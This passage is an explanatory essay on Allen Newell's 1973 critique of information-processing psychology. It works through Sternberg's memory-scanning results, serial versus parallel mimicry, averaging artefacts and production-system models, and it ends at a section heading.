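# Newell's call for psychology to explain a genuine slab of human behaviour, and the division of AI into sub-fields

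## Psychology and artificial intelligence around 1973

Allen Newell, an American computer scientist and psychologist, published *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) as a commentary on a set of psychological experiments. He admired the experiments but doubted that such work was adding up to a science of the mind, and he asked for theories that would each cover "a genuine slab of human behavior". He cited artificial intelligence (AI), his other field, as an example of one where work did accumulate. But AI was itself dividing into sub-fields, whose members barely spoke to one another, as the writer Pamela McCorduck later described.

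### The mind as a processor of information

The experimenters Newell addressed practised information-processing psychology. They treated the mind as a system that takes in information, stores it, transforms it and uses it to choose an action, roughly as a computer does with data, and they tried to identify the system's stores and operations. The approach was fairly new. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the rewards that had followed earlier behaviour and avoided discussing inner events, had dominated American psychology for decades. B. F. Skinner, the most famous of them, still contributed to the first of Carnegie's symposia on cognition in 1965. Almost everything Newell heard at the eighth symposium, in 1972, supported what he called "a view of man as a processor of information".

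Nobody can observe a mental operation, and the person performing it often cannot describe it, but an experimenter can time it. Reaction time is the interval between a signal and the response to it, usually well under a second. If two versions of a task differ only in how many times the mind must carry out an operation, the experimenter can use the difference in reaction time to calculate how long that operation takes. Much of the evidence in information-processing psychology came from such comparisons.

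Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, ran one of the best-known experiments of this type. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) studied how people retrieve something they have only just memorised. Eight undergraduates saw lists of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. Subjects pulled one lever if that digit had been in the list and another if it had not, and Sternberg set the payoffs to encourage both speed and accuracy. Subjects pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of the trials.

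The average times lay almost exactly on a straight line:

reaction time ≈ 397 milliseconds + 38 milliseconds × (number of digits in memory)

An answer took about 435 milliseconds with one digit in memory and about 625 with six, an increase of 38 milliseconds for each added digit. Sternberg took the 38 milliseconds to be the time needed to compare the test digit with one remembered digit. The remaining 397 milliseconds cover whatever does not depend on the length of the list, such as forming an image of the test digit and moving the arm. On this reading, people make between 25 and 30 comparisons a second, about four times as fast as they can silently pronounce the names of digits. They therefore cannot be scanning the list by reciting it to themselves, although subjects reported reciting it while they waited.

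The "yes" answers were more surprising, because their line climbed about as steeply as the line for "no" answers. For lists of two to six digits the two slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds, which is within the error of measurement. If people stopped on finding a match, they would check all *s* digits when the test digit was absent but only (*s* + 1)/2 on average when it was present, so the "yes" line would climb half as steeply. Sternberg concluded that the scan is exhaustive, meaning that it runs to the end of the list even after finding a match. He granted that this looks wasteful, but suggested that checking for a match might itself be slow, in which case one check at the end would take less time than a check after every comparison.

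Sternberg's reaction times rose with the number of remembered digits, so the mind could not have been comparing the test digit with all of them in comparisons that started and finished together. If the comparisons started together but each took its own variable time, and the answer waited for the slowest, reaction times would also rise with the length of the list, because the slowest of six comparisons tends to take longer than the slowest of two. But there is a mathematical limit to how fast they can rise in this way, and Sternberg's times rose faster. This rules out simultaneous comparisons whose durations are independent of one another.

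In a second experiment, six other subjects kept the same one, two or four digits in mind for a whole block of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, so practice with a particular set of digits had not made the scan faster. Later measurements were close to this. *Effect of a Simple Experimental Control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2023) cites a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item from Sternberg's 1975 review. Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were then studying, and two of them came from this task. Response time increased linearly with the number of digits, and the search continued after a match was found.

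### Allen Newell

Newell studied physics at Stanford, gave up graduate work in mathematics at Princeton after a year, and joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. There he helped to set up a full-scale simulation of an air-defence station to study how its crew made decisions. The crew needed radar pictures to look at, so Newell and a RAND programmer, J. C. Shaw, got a primitive calculating machine to print them. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), this work led the two men to discover that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. Herbert Simon, a consultant to the laboratory from 1952, drew the same lesson from it. In the autumn of 1954 Newell heard a talk about a running program that learned to recognise letters. He later called this his conversion experience, and from then on he meant to understand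 human thought by simulating it.

Newell moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to work with Simon. They had planned to work on chess, but with Shaw they turned to the simpler problem of proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, partly because Simon owned a copy. Their program, the Logic Theorist, was one of the first working AI programs. It worked back from the theorem it had to prove towards the axioms, using rules of thumb to pick promising steps from the many possible at each point. Simon carried out the program's steps by hand on 15 December 1955 to show that the scheme was feasible, and on 9 August 1956 a computer running it proved its first theorem.

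The Logic Theorist could only do logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, which the three men began in 1957, used a method that was not tied to any one subject. They called it means-ends analysis, and Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with a journey from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The program compares the present situation with the goal and finds that the main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference and picks a commercial flight. The traveller cannot board a plane yet because he has no ticket and is not at an airport, so the program treats getting to the airport and buying a ticket as a new, smaller problem and applies the same method to it.

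Newell and Simon studied problem solving by recording people as they thought aloud. Reaction times suit tasks that take under a second, but a person may spend many minutes on a logic problem, and the total time reveals little about the steps taken. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, recalls that he and Newell drew means-ends analysis from the record of a single subject solving logic problems in the summer of 1957. They had to defend this kind of evidence because psychologists had long since rejected introspection, the older practice of having people report on their own minds. Newell and Simon gathered fifteen years of this work into a large book, *Human Problem Solving* (1972).

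By then Newell had been a professor at Carnegie for more than a decade, and Simon describes him as a major figure in both the psychology and computer science departments. In 1975 ACM, the main professional society for computing, gave Newell and Simon its Turing Award, citing both AI and the psychology of human cognition. Newell was also the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Allen Newell*, a president of the Cognitive Science Society.

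### The symposium of May 1972

Carnegie's eighth annual symposium on cognition, held on 19 May 1972, was about visual information processing. William Chase, a Carnegie psychologist, collected the papers in *Visual Information Processing* (1973) and asked Newell to comment on the other speakers' work as discussant.

The papers on Newell's list show roughly what the field was doing. David Klahr studied how people know the number of dots in front of them, including subitizing, the ability to name a small number at a glance without counting. Michael Posner studied the different codes in which the mind holds what it sees and hears. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had timed people as they rotated a picture in their heads. Chase and Simon studied what strong chess players see when they look at a board. In the book's section on language, Herbert Clark, Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just wrote about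 how people match sentences to what they perceive, and John Bransford and Marcia Johnson wrote about what people must already know to understand what they read.

Newell named several of the speakers among his favourite experimenters. He opened by calling himself "a man who is half and half", delighted with the work but also distressed by it, and he spent most of the commentary explaining his distress. In a second chapter for the book, he discussed production systems, programs made only of if-then rules, and applied one to Sternberg's memory task.

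Newell's commentary, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, appears under both 1972 and 1973. Carnegie Mellon issued it as a technical report in May 1973, while *Visual Information Processing*, the book containing it, was still in press. The publisher's catalogue dates the book to 19 October 1973. A reformatted copy of the commentary gives 1972, the year of the symposium.

### Architecture, task model, free parameter

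Psychologists who build working models of the mind need to separate what stays the same across tasks from what changes. The part that stays the same is the *cognitive architecture*, which consists of the memories, the basic operations, and the mechanism that selects the next operation. Newell later defined an architecture as "a fixed set of mechanisms" that lets a system acquire the contents of a memory and use them in pursuit of goals, and he compared it to computer hardware. An architecture limits what a system can do at once, but it does not determine which task the system performs.

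A *task model* is the knowledge that a modeller adds to an architecture so that it can do a particular task. In cooking, the task model would be the recipe. The General Problem Solver made the same division. It always used the same method of reducing differences, and the programmer supplied a separate description of each task. For the journey to California, the description would hold the places a traveller can be and the means of getting between them. With a different description, the program could work on a puzzle in logic. Soar, the architecture Newell worked on for the last decade of his life, grew out of the same idea.

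A *free parameter* is a number in a model that the modeller sets by fitting the data instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose a commuter predicts the length of a drive by starting from a base time and adding a set number of seconds for every traffic light. If the commuter chooses the number of seconds that best matches last month's drives, it is a free parameter, and a good match to those drives is only weak evidence for the model. If the commuter instead times the waits at the lights and uses their average, the number is no longer free, and last month's drives provide a better test of the model.

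Sternberg's line has two free parameters, the 397 milliseconds and the 38. He had six points, one for each length of list. Two points would not have tested the line, because a straight line can be drawn through any two. Newell also mentions a model that needed half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time to move an item between memories and the time to carry out an operation. Donald Dansereau built it for his 1969 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon to simulate how people multiply in their heads, with problems like 17 × 638. He measured the parameters in a series of small separate experiments, so he did not have to adjust them to fit the multiplication times that the model was supposed to predict.

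### Pamela McCorduck

McCorduck (1940–2021) was born in Liverpool, grew up in the United States and took a degree in English literature at Berkeley. She was neither a psychologist nor a computer scientist, but in the 1960s she worked at Stanford alongside Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who became a leading figure in AI. She moved to Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, when her husband, Joseph Traub, became head of the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, and she taught English at the University of Pittsburgh. Aupperlee (2021), in *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity*, repeats a story McCorduck liked to tell about luring Simon in with an offer of sherry as he walked home from campus.

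McCorduck was living among the founders of AI when she decided to write their history. Her recorded interviews with Newell, Simon and others are now in the archives at Carnegie Mellon. The founders did not always share her view of what they had been doing. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Shaw, who told her that he saw AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of well-defined planning problems, and had never seen it as the menace of science fiction.

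McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* appeared in 1979, the year she left Pittsburgh for New York. The publisher of her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, calls the earlier book the first modern history of AI. An enlarged edition in 2004 extended the history to cover the intervening twenty-five years.

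## Newell's argument that good experiments were not adding up

Newell had planned to open his commentary with a calculation. He would draw a line on the blackboard, pick one of the day's speakers at random, and mark the year of the speaker's doctorate and the current year. From the number of papers the speaker had written between those years, he would estimate how many more the speaker would write before retiring. At the same rate, someone who had written thirty papers in ten years would write seventy-five more in the twenty-five years before retirement. Newell would then suppose that all of those papers already existed, each as good as the one the audience had just heard, and ask whether psychology would now have "a science of man adequate in power and commensurate with his complexity".

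He decided that this was too harsh to do to visitors, and asked the same question about the whole field instead. He imagined psychologists carrying on in their current style for thirty years, discovering another hundred phenomena and posing another forty theoretical questions. Newell could not convince himself that a mature science would result, even if every paper was excellent.

### Fifty-nine phenomena and twenty-four oppositions

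Newell wrote his list of 59 phenomena in a few minutes, leaving out any for which he did not know at least one follow-up study. Besides Sternberg's two results, it includes the moon illusion (the moon looks bigger near the horizon), the widening of people's pupils when something interests them, and the recency effect (people who recall a list in any order they like remember its last few items best). Each discovery had led to many experiments on what the effect depended on, and those had raised questions for still more. Newell thought this was a sign of vitality and hoped the number of phenomena would double in ten years.

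Newell worried about how psychologists explained the phenomena. Mostly they posed a binary opposition, a question with two possible answers, and ran experiments to decide between the answers. He listed 24 of these oppositions. Some were very old, such as nature versus nurture. Others came from the new psychology, including whether people have one memory or separate short-term and long-term memories, whether the mind handles several items serially (one after another) or in parallel (all at once), and whether a memory search is exhaustive or stops when it finds a match. A few asked only whether something exists, such as subliminal perception (perceiving things too faint or brief to notice).

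Newell compared this way of working to the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Richards, in *How to Play Twenty Questions with Nature and Win*, an MIT memo on perception, remarks on how quickly children guess the object. A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty of them can pick out one object from about a million (2²⁰). By the same arithmetic, answers to 24 independent oppositions would pick out one theory of the mind from almost 17 million.

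But the game's arithmetic works only if the player gets an answer to each question before asking the next, and Newell saw no sign of that in psychology. When he looked back at the older oppositions, he found that the issues became less clear over time, until psychologists tired of them or moved on.

While Newell was preparing his remarks, he received a new issue of *Science* that contained an example. When people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three different items in the right, they find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them pair by pair. Since the 1950s, the explanation had been that attention takes time to switch between the ears, and hundreds of papers had argued over it. Now Arthur Wingfield and Dennis Byrnes proposed that items fade from short-term memory at a steady rate, and that the order of reporting matters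 only because it changes how long each item must be remembered. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their article would not settle the issue either.

Newell came to this view as the symposium's discussant. To fit the papers together, he followed their references back to earlier papers, often by the same people and just as good, and from those to still earlier ones. Very little of each paper was carried over into the next. He spends most of the commentary trying to explain why.

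### People choose their methods

Newell's explanation starts from the claim that the "most fundamental fact about behavior is that it is programmable." Someone who takes part in an experiment has a goal and decides how to reach it. Newell held that a psychologist can predict what the person will do from the person's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed machinery of the mind. Together these leave a small collection of methods that the person could use. The method in use determines the behaviour, so a psychologist who does not know the method cannot predict the behaviour. Newell therefore proposed a First Injunction of Psychological Experimentation, which is to know the method your subject is using to perform the task.

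The speakers at the symposium were already struggling with this. In Klahr's graph of the time people took to name the number of dots on a screen, the last point was slightly too low. He suggested that his subjects knew there were never more than five dots, so they could stop at five without checking for a sixth. Cooper and Shepard had to ask which way people turned a mental picture when it was nearly upside down and either direction would do.

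Explanations like Klahr's are often right, but Newell was troubled that nothing limits how many can be proposed. Any critic can reopen a finding by thinking of one more method the subjects might have used. Newell thought this made psychology harder than other sciences, since the same person may do the same task in radically different ways depending on what they know, what they want and small details of the payoff. Two laboratories that run nearly identical experiments may therefore be measuring different mental processes.

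### Averages that describe nobody

Newell's second injunction was "Never average over methods". Averaging across people who are doing different things gives garbage or, worse, a false regularity. His classic example was the learning curve.

Imagine learners who answer a question with two choices, over and over. At first each learner guesses and is right half the time. On each trial there is a 0.2 chance that the learner suddenly grasps the answer, and from the next trial on he or she is always right. Nobody is ever partway. On trial *n* a learner has had *n* − 1 chances to grasp the answer, so the share of learners still guessing is 0.8^(n−1). Half of the guessers' answers are wrong and nobody else makes mistakes, so the average score is

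average proportion correct on trial *n* = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8^(n−1)

| Trial | Learners still guessing | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 41% | 80% |
| 10 | 13% | 93% |

The averages rise smoothly, so a psychologist who saw only them would conclude that people learn gradually. On trial 5 the average score is 80 percent, but every learner scores either 50 or 100 percent.

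The same curve also fits a theory in which every learner improves gradually, with a chance of a mistake that starts at a half and shrinks by a fifth on every trial. The average is again exactly 1 − 0.5 × 0.8^(n−1). Gradual versus all-or-none learning is the third opposition on Newell's list, and no amount of averaged data of this kind could decide it, but individual records could. If learning is all-or-none, a learner who makes a last mistake on trial 8 was guessing until then, so the answers on trials 1 to 7 should be right about half the time with no upward trend. If learning is gradual, those answers should improve from trial to trial.

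Newell found two symposium papers that came close to hiding a result by averaging different cases together. He credited the speakers with avoiding the error because they had published the data both before and after separating the cases. In one of the papers, Cooper and Shepard had measurements in which the time to rotate a mental picture was not proportional to the angle. When they averaged over all the starting positions, the times fell on a straight line. Newell wrote that if they had seen the line first, they might never have noticed there was anything to explain.

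Klahr's case came from his work on subitizing. In one analysis, each additional dot added 66 milliseconds to the response time. When he looked only at responses that one subject made in a single glance, without moving their eyes, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. Sternberg's figure for scanning remembered digits was 38 milliseconds per digit. People therefore appear to scan dots more slowly than remembered digits by Klahr's first figure, and faster by his second. Klahr restricted the subjects and the eye movements at the same time, so some of the fall may come from the choice of subject.

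Newell asked whether Klahr had now "touched bottom", so that interpretation could begin, but apparently he had not. Psychologists have since usually reported times of 40 to 100 milliseconds per dot for up to three, four or five dots, and 250 to 300 for each dot beyond that. The older figure falls in the lower range, but the purified one does not. Balakrishnan and Ashby (1991) ran rigorous statistical tests on two standard accounts of these data, including the simple one in which response times follow a shallow straight line and then a steep one. Neither fitted satisfactorily.

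### The missing control structure

To work out which methods a person could use, a psychologist needs a theory of how the mind sequences its operations. Newell called the mechanism that does this the control structure and explained it using the programming language Fortran. Fortran supplies basic operations, such as adding two numbers or taking a logarithm, and rules that determine which operation comes next. Statements run in order, some repeat, and some run only if a condition holds. Without those rules, a list of operations isn't enough to determine what a program can do or how long it will take.

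In Sternberg's memory task, for example, the mind could check for a match after every comparison or only once, at the end. The two arrangements use the same operations and differ only in control, but they predict different reaction times. With a theory of the mind's control structure, a psychologist could work out whether people can run both arrangements and what each would require of them.

Newell thought that the best work of the time left this out, and his main example was a paper he admired. In 1968, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin had proposed that information passes through a brief sensory store into a small short-term store, and from there into a long-term one. They applied the model to several tasks with numerical precision. The subtitle of their paper refers to "control processes", the things people do to manage their memories, such as repeating a telephone number. But as Newell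 read them, Atkinson and Shiffrin made up new control processes for each task, so in effect they had one model of the stores and many separate models of behaviour. If modellers can choose a new sequence of steps for each task, that choice acts much like a free parameter, making a good fit easier to get and less informative.

He had a similar complaint about the flow diagrams in several of the symposium papers, which showed stages of processing as boxes joined by arrows. These were better than having no account of the whole process. But a diagram cannot perform the task, so its author never has to find out what is missing. Newell suggested that readers compare the diagrams of short-term memory in Donald Broadbent's 1958 and 1971 books to see how well such diagrams accumulate knowledge.

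### Results joined by summaries

The last cause Newell named is the way psychologists connected one experiment with another. He praised Posner's symposium paper for relating several sets of experiments, but found the links extraordinarily loose. An author summarises each earlier study in one line, usually by giving the side of an opposition that it supported, and sets this next to the new result. This leaves out details such as how long the items were on the screen, how much practice people had and what the times were. A reader then cannot tell whether the old and new results are compatible unless they contradict each other glaringly, as when one study claims that there is one memory and another claims that there are two.

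This is also why a single study could challenge such a large body of work. Wingfield and Byrnes offered a new account of one result, and nobody expected them to show that the steady fading they proposed was consistent with everything else known about short-term memory. Newell wanted a challenge to one part of a pattern of results to count only if its author showed that it also fit, or successfully challenged, a substantial part of the rest. He knew his audience would find this standard novel, and he said that the Wingfield and Byrnes paper was theoretically irresponsible by that standard. His three remedies, which include building a theory for one whole slab of behaviour, were all ways of forcing experimenters to make their results fit together in detail.

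### Why serial and parallel models can look the same

Newell blamed the unsettled oppositions on how psychologists worked. He did not mention that some of these oppositions stayed unsettled because the usual experiment could not have distinguished between the two answers. The best-studied case is serial versus parallel processing, where the usual experiment was Sternberg's.

Sternberg had ruled out one kind of parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together and do not slow each other down. Suppose a comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average and has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond however long it has been running. If all the comparisons must finish before the person answers, one digit takes 38 milliseconds on average, two take 57 and six take about 93, so each extra digit adds less time. Sternberg's times rose in a straight line, by 38 milliseconds a digit,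 or about 228 for six.

The mathematical psychologist James Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that this does not rule out a vast class of parallel models in which the comparisons compete for a limited capacity. An example with two digits is enough to show how such a model can imitate a serial one.

In the serial model, the mind compares one digit and then the other. Each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, with about a 1 in 38 chance of finishing in any given millisecond. The two together take 76 milliseconds on average.

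In the parallel model, both comparisons start at once and share the mind's capacity equally. Each runs at half speed, so each has about a 1 in 76 chance of finishing in a given millisecond. The chance that either one finishes is twice that, again 1 in 38, so the first takes 38 milliseconds on average. The other then gets all the capacity, which raises its chance of finishing to 1 in 38 per millisecond, and it takes another 38 milliseconds on average, for a total of 76.

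The two models predict the same averages and the same spread of reaction times, because at every moment the chance that a comparison finishes is the same in both. Running more subjects would not help tell them apart. With six digits, each comparison in the parallel model starts with a sixth of the capacity, and the total averages 228 milliseconds, just as in the serial model. A strictly parallel mind of this kind would have produced Sternberg's straight line.

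Townsend had published results of this kind by 1971, a year before the symposium at which Newell spoke. In 1976 and 1977 he and Dirk Vorberg proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. Experimental tests of the question became scarce after the early 1970s, and Townsend suggests that this may be partly because of the mimicry. Many researchers still treated a rising straight line as a sign of serial processing, and by 1977 some were defending this as the simpler interpretation. Townsend replied that people soon forget they adopted a convention and come to treat "as if serial" as "serial".

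A line that rises with the number of items shows that capacity is limited. A flat line is much better evidence, in this case for parallel processing, because a mind that takes no longer over six items than over one can hardly be going through them one at a time. So the standard experiment can sometimes strongly support parallel processing but can never strongly support serial processing, and Townsend thought psychologists had paid too little attention to this.

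He also collected experiments that can distinguish serial from parallel processing. One measures how accurately people respond when they see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial processor has only about 40 milliseconds for each item in the first condition and 200 in the second, so it should do much worse when the items appear together. Two teams, in 1969 and 1972, ran this experiment and found evidence of parallel processing. Another experiment fills the display with targets, any one of which is enough for a "yes". A serial processor needs to examine only one item, so the number of targets should make no difference. Most parallel processors should get faster as targets are added, because the quickest of six comparisons tends to beat the quickest of two. These results, too, have mostly favoured parallel processing.

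No single test detects every model. The experiment with many targets would not detect the shared-capacity model described above, because that model's first comparison finishes after 38 milliseconds on average, however many are running. Townsend therefore recommends using several tests together.

### The case for asking binary questions

Newell's picture of twenty questions closely resembles advice that many scientists took seriously. In "Strong Inference", published in *Science* in 1964, the American biophysicist John Platt urged scientists to write down the alternative hypotheses for every problem, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and then start again with the hypotheses that survived. He compared this to climbing a tree, where the result of each experiment determines which branch to take at a fork. He thought fields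 such as molecular biology moved faster than others because their scientists habitually worked this way.

Newell's commentary does not cite Platt, but its arguments can be used to reply to him. Platt's procedure requires a clean result, and a result is not clean if the subjects were using several methods. Unlike molecules, subjects can change their method when the experimenter changes the payoff. The procedure also requires that the experiment actually exclude something. Sternberg's work was about as close to Platt's ideal as psychology came, with explicit alternatives, very regular data and a definite exclusion, but it excluded less than most of its readers believed.

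On this evidence, binary questions are not hopeless but are harder to ask than they look, which is roughly Townsend's position. Mathematics cannot establish whether the mind is serial or parallel, but it can show in advance whether an experiment could distinguish the two or would confuse them with something else, such as limited capacity. He thought it foolish for so young a field to choose between testing oppositions and building general models, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

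The most pointed answer came from Newell's closest collaborator, Simon, in the final chapter of a book on fluent speech that Ronald Cole edited in 1980. The chapter was called "How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature". Several of the book's contributors had referred to Newell's remarks, and Simon thought that some of the other chapters showed a way to win. One, by Sternberg and three colleagues, reported that the time people need to begin a rehearsed burst of speech or typing rises linearly with the number of items in it. Another, by John Sorensen and William Cooper, dealt with how the grammar of a sentence affects the pitch of the voice. Newell also contributed a chapter, on how a speech-recognition program called Harpy might fit into a general theory of human thought.

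It is debatable whether these studies answer Newell, because he doubted that the findings of many teams would combine, not that one good team could pursue a question through a series of careful experiments. Sternberg's study is a better counterexample than most because it found the same pattern in two activities as different as talking and typing.

Newell conceded a good deal in 1973. "Of course I caricature," he wrote, though he thought the caricature had some merit. He acknowledged that a few psychologists were already building quantitative theories that covered whole classes of phenomena. Half of him was "tickled pink" at the progress of the previous ten years, and he ended by allowing that this half might be right and that psychologists who carried on as before might work out the essential structure of the mind by 1992. He chose 1992 because he expected to retire then, and he died that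 year. He also continued to use oppositions himself, organising a history of AI around them about ten years after the symposium.

### Three of the oppositions since 1973

Neither side has won the debate over serial versus parallel processing, and the best tests give different answers for different tasks. In one series of experiments on judging whether patterns matched, simple patterns gave some indication of parallel processing, while complex ones seemed to force people to take them one at a time. Townsend warned that even the answer from a sound test may hold only locally, because in psychology a small change in circumstances usually changes the result. Two decades later Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still described the two kinds of model as "shockingly hard to tell apart". They argue that an experimenter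 has to consider at the same time when the process stops, whether the items affect one another, and how much capacity there is. Researchers had often confused these properties with the question of serial or parallel.

Newell's list also includes exhaustive versus self-terminating search, which concerns when the process stops, so this opposition and serial versus parallel cannot be settled separately. Experiments also differ on when the search stops. Sternberg concluded that people search their memory serially and exhaustively, whereas A. H. C. van der Heijden's 1975 study of people looking for targets in a visual display supported a parallel search that stops on finding a target.

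Psychologists still disagree about whether there is one memory or two. Newell associated this question with Arthur Melton, who had argued in the 1960s for a single memory. The modern single-memory view holds that short-term memory is just the currently active part of long-term memory, together with a focus of attention. Dennis Norris, a psychologist at Cambridge, objected in 2017 that this cannot do everything short-term memory does. For example, activating the long-term entries for 7 and 4 is not enough to remember the sequence 7, 4, 7, because it does not record that the 7 came twice or where. Norris concluded that the extra computations need a separate system. Nelson Cowan, the best-known advocate of the activation view, replied in 2019 that it makes more sense to regard all of these computations as part of one system of activated long-term memory. *The need for a separate short-term memory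 system won't go away* (Norris, 2019) answered that calling the extra computations part of activated long-term memory does not remove the need for a separate system to carry them out. The argument has moved on since 1973 and now concerns specific computations that any memory must perform. But Norris and Cowan disagree partly about whether to count the machinery as one system or two, and it is hard to think of a reaction-time experiment that would decide that.

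## Newell's three remedies and the slab of behaviour

Newell suggested three compatible courses of action, though he did not claim to know exactly what psychologists should do. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task. They could choose one complex task and analyse all of it. Or they could keep their many small tasks and write one program that performs them all.

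Newell meant the complete models to supply the missing control structure. Without it, a critic can always think of another method the subjects might have used. His other two suggestions mainly address the problem that experimental results are connected only by one-line summaries. If every experiment has to supply part of the same theory, nobody can ignore the details of the experiments.

### Models that perform the task

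At the symposium, Chase and Simon's work on chess came closest to what Newell wanted. Simon and a colleague, Gilmartin, had written a program that, unlike a flow diagram, could carry out the experimental task.

Newell still found two things missing. The program's control structure did not model how people control their own thinking, and he thought most people who wrote simulations treated control about as casually as those who drew flow diagrams. The theory also explained how masters could recognise more patterns than weaker players, but not why they play better. Newell saw a possible explanation, that each familiar pattern might bring a particular move to mind, but he wanted someone to build a program that worked this way and see whether it played as the theory predicted.

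Newell's department was already promoting programs of this kind. Anderson (1973), in *Computer Science Research Review 1972-1973*, describes a nine-day workshop that Carnegie's computer scientists and psychologists ran on programming systems with psychological theory built into them. The participants spent the workshop at the computer, partly to find out whether this was a better way to exchange ideas than listening to talks. The department judged it a success and held seven smaller workshops that summer.

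### Production systems

Newell knew of only one model of human control processes, the production system. The logician Emil Post had proposed production systems in 1943 as a general model of computation, and Newell and Simon had used them in *Human Problem Solving* to describe people solving puzzles in logic and arithmetic and choosing moves in chess. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide a production system into a set of if-then rules, a store of data, and an interpreter. Psychologists treat the store as a model of working memory, the small amount of information a person has in mind at one time. On each cycle the interpreter finds a rule whose "if" part matches the contents of the memory and carries out its "then" part, which is called firing the rule. Firing changes the memory, so a different rule may match on the next cycle.

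In Fortran, the order of the statements largely determines what happens next. A production system has no such order and keeps no separate record of how far it has got, so whatever determines the next step has to be in working memory. This ties the theory of control to the theory of memory. If a person can hold only a few things in mind, that limits how complicated a method they can follow.

A toy model, much simpler than Newell's own, can do Sternberg's memory task. Suppose the list is 3, 7, 9 and the test digit is 7. The working memory holds the test digit, the remembered digits still waiting for a check, at most one digit under comparison, and possibly a note, "found". There are five rules:

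1. If no digit is under comparison and some are waiting, take the next one for comparison.
2. If the digit under comparison is the same as the test digit, write "found" and put the digit aside.
3. If the digit under comparison differs from the test digit, put it aside.
4. If no digit is under comparison, none is waiting and the memory holds "found", answer "yes".
5. If no digit is under comparison, none is waiting and the memory does not hold "found", answer "no".

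| Cycle | Rule that fires | Under comparison afterwards | Still waiting | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7, 9 | |
| 2 | 3 | | 7, 9 | |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 | |
| 4 | 2 | | 9 | found |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | | found |
| 6 | 3 | | | found |
| 7 | 4 (answers "yes") | | | found |

Each digit takes two cycles and the answer takes one, so a list of *n* digits takes 2*n* + 1 cycles whether or not the test digit is in it. Suppose that a cycle takes 19 milliseconds, and that everything outside the rules, such as seeing the digit and moving the arm, takes 378. Then

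reaction time = 378 + 19 × (2*n* + 1) = 397 + 38*n* milliseconds

which is Sternberg's line. The 19 and the 378 are free parameters, chosen here to give that line, so the match in the numbers is no evidence for the model. The rules do predict two things whatever values the parameters have. The times rise in a straight line, and they rise equally steeply for "yes" and "no".

If rule 2 instead answers "yes" at once, rule 4 can no longer fire and can be deleted. The same trial then ends on cycle 4. If the test digit is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, a "yes" takes *n* + 1 cycles on average, while a "no" still takes 2*n* + 1, so the "yes" line is half as steep as the "no" line.

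A third program needs only two rules, one that answers "yes" if any remembered digit matches the test digit and one that answers "no" if none does. It takes one cycle however long the list is.

| Rules | Cycles for the trial above | "Yes", 3 digits | "Yes", 6 digits | "No", 6 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every digit | 7 | 511 ms | 625 ms | 625 ms |
| Stop at a match | 4 | 454 ms | 511 ms | 625 ms |
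| Match all at once | 1 | 397 ms | 397 ms | 397 ms |

All three programs answer correctly, so only their times distinguish them, and Sternberg's times agree with the first. The third program compares the test digit with everything in working memory in one cycle. If the mind can do this, people have a much faster method available that they do not seem to use, and the theorist has to explain why or assume an architecture that does not allow such a match. Newell wanted psychologists to face this kind of question. Given a definite control structure, finding the subject's method becomes like finding a program that does a job in a given programming language. Several programs may work, but each predicts how much time and memory the job will take.

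### Newell's model of the memory task

Newell carried out this exercise in his companion chapter with a production system called PSG. Davis and King report that he began with a simple set of rules, which gave correct answers but did not reproduce the way people's response times depend on the length of the list. He added new hypotheses about how people bring the digits into memory and eventually got a good simulation from a small number of rules. The work also led him to a new hypothesis that some of the timing effects come from decoding rather than searching.

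PSG's memory could hold several symbols bundled into one item. Suppose, in the toy model, that people store the digits as a bundle and have to unpack it, at 38 milliseconds a digit, before any rule can match them. The two-rule program then answers in one cycle, and the total is again 397 + 38*n* milliseconds for both "yes" and "no". Sternberg had to explain why people would keep searching after they had found a match. If the time goes into unpacking, there is no continued search to explain, because the comparison comes after all the digits are unpacked.

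This supports Newell's case against binary oppositions, because neither side of "exhaustive versus self-terminating search" allowed for an answer in which the search takes almost no time. But writing a complete program added unpacking as a possible explanation without ruling out an exhaustive scan, because the straight line fits both, just as it fits both Townsend's serial and parallel models.

PSG's rules could also make humanlike mistakes. In Davis and King's simplified example, the memory holds five items. New items enter at the front, items that a rule has just matched move to the front, and anything beyond the fifth place is lost. After two cycles, three of the original five items are gone. In the toy model, a program with a memory this small might lose the note "found" before the last cycle and wrongly answer "no". So a set of rules can predict errors as well as times, and Newell's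 simulations showed how one strategy might be faster but less accurate.

### One complex task, all of it

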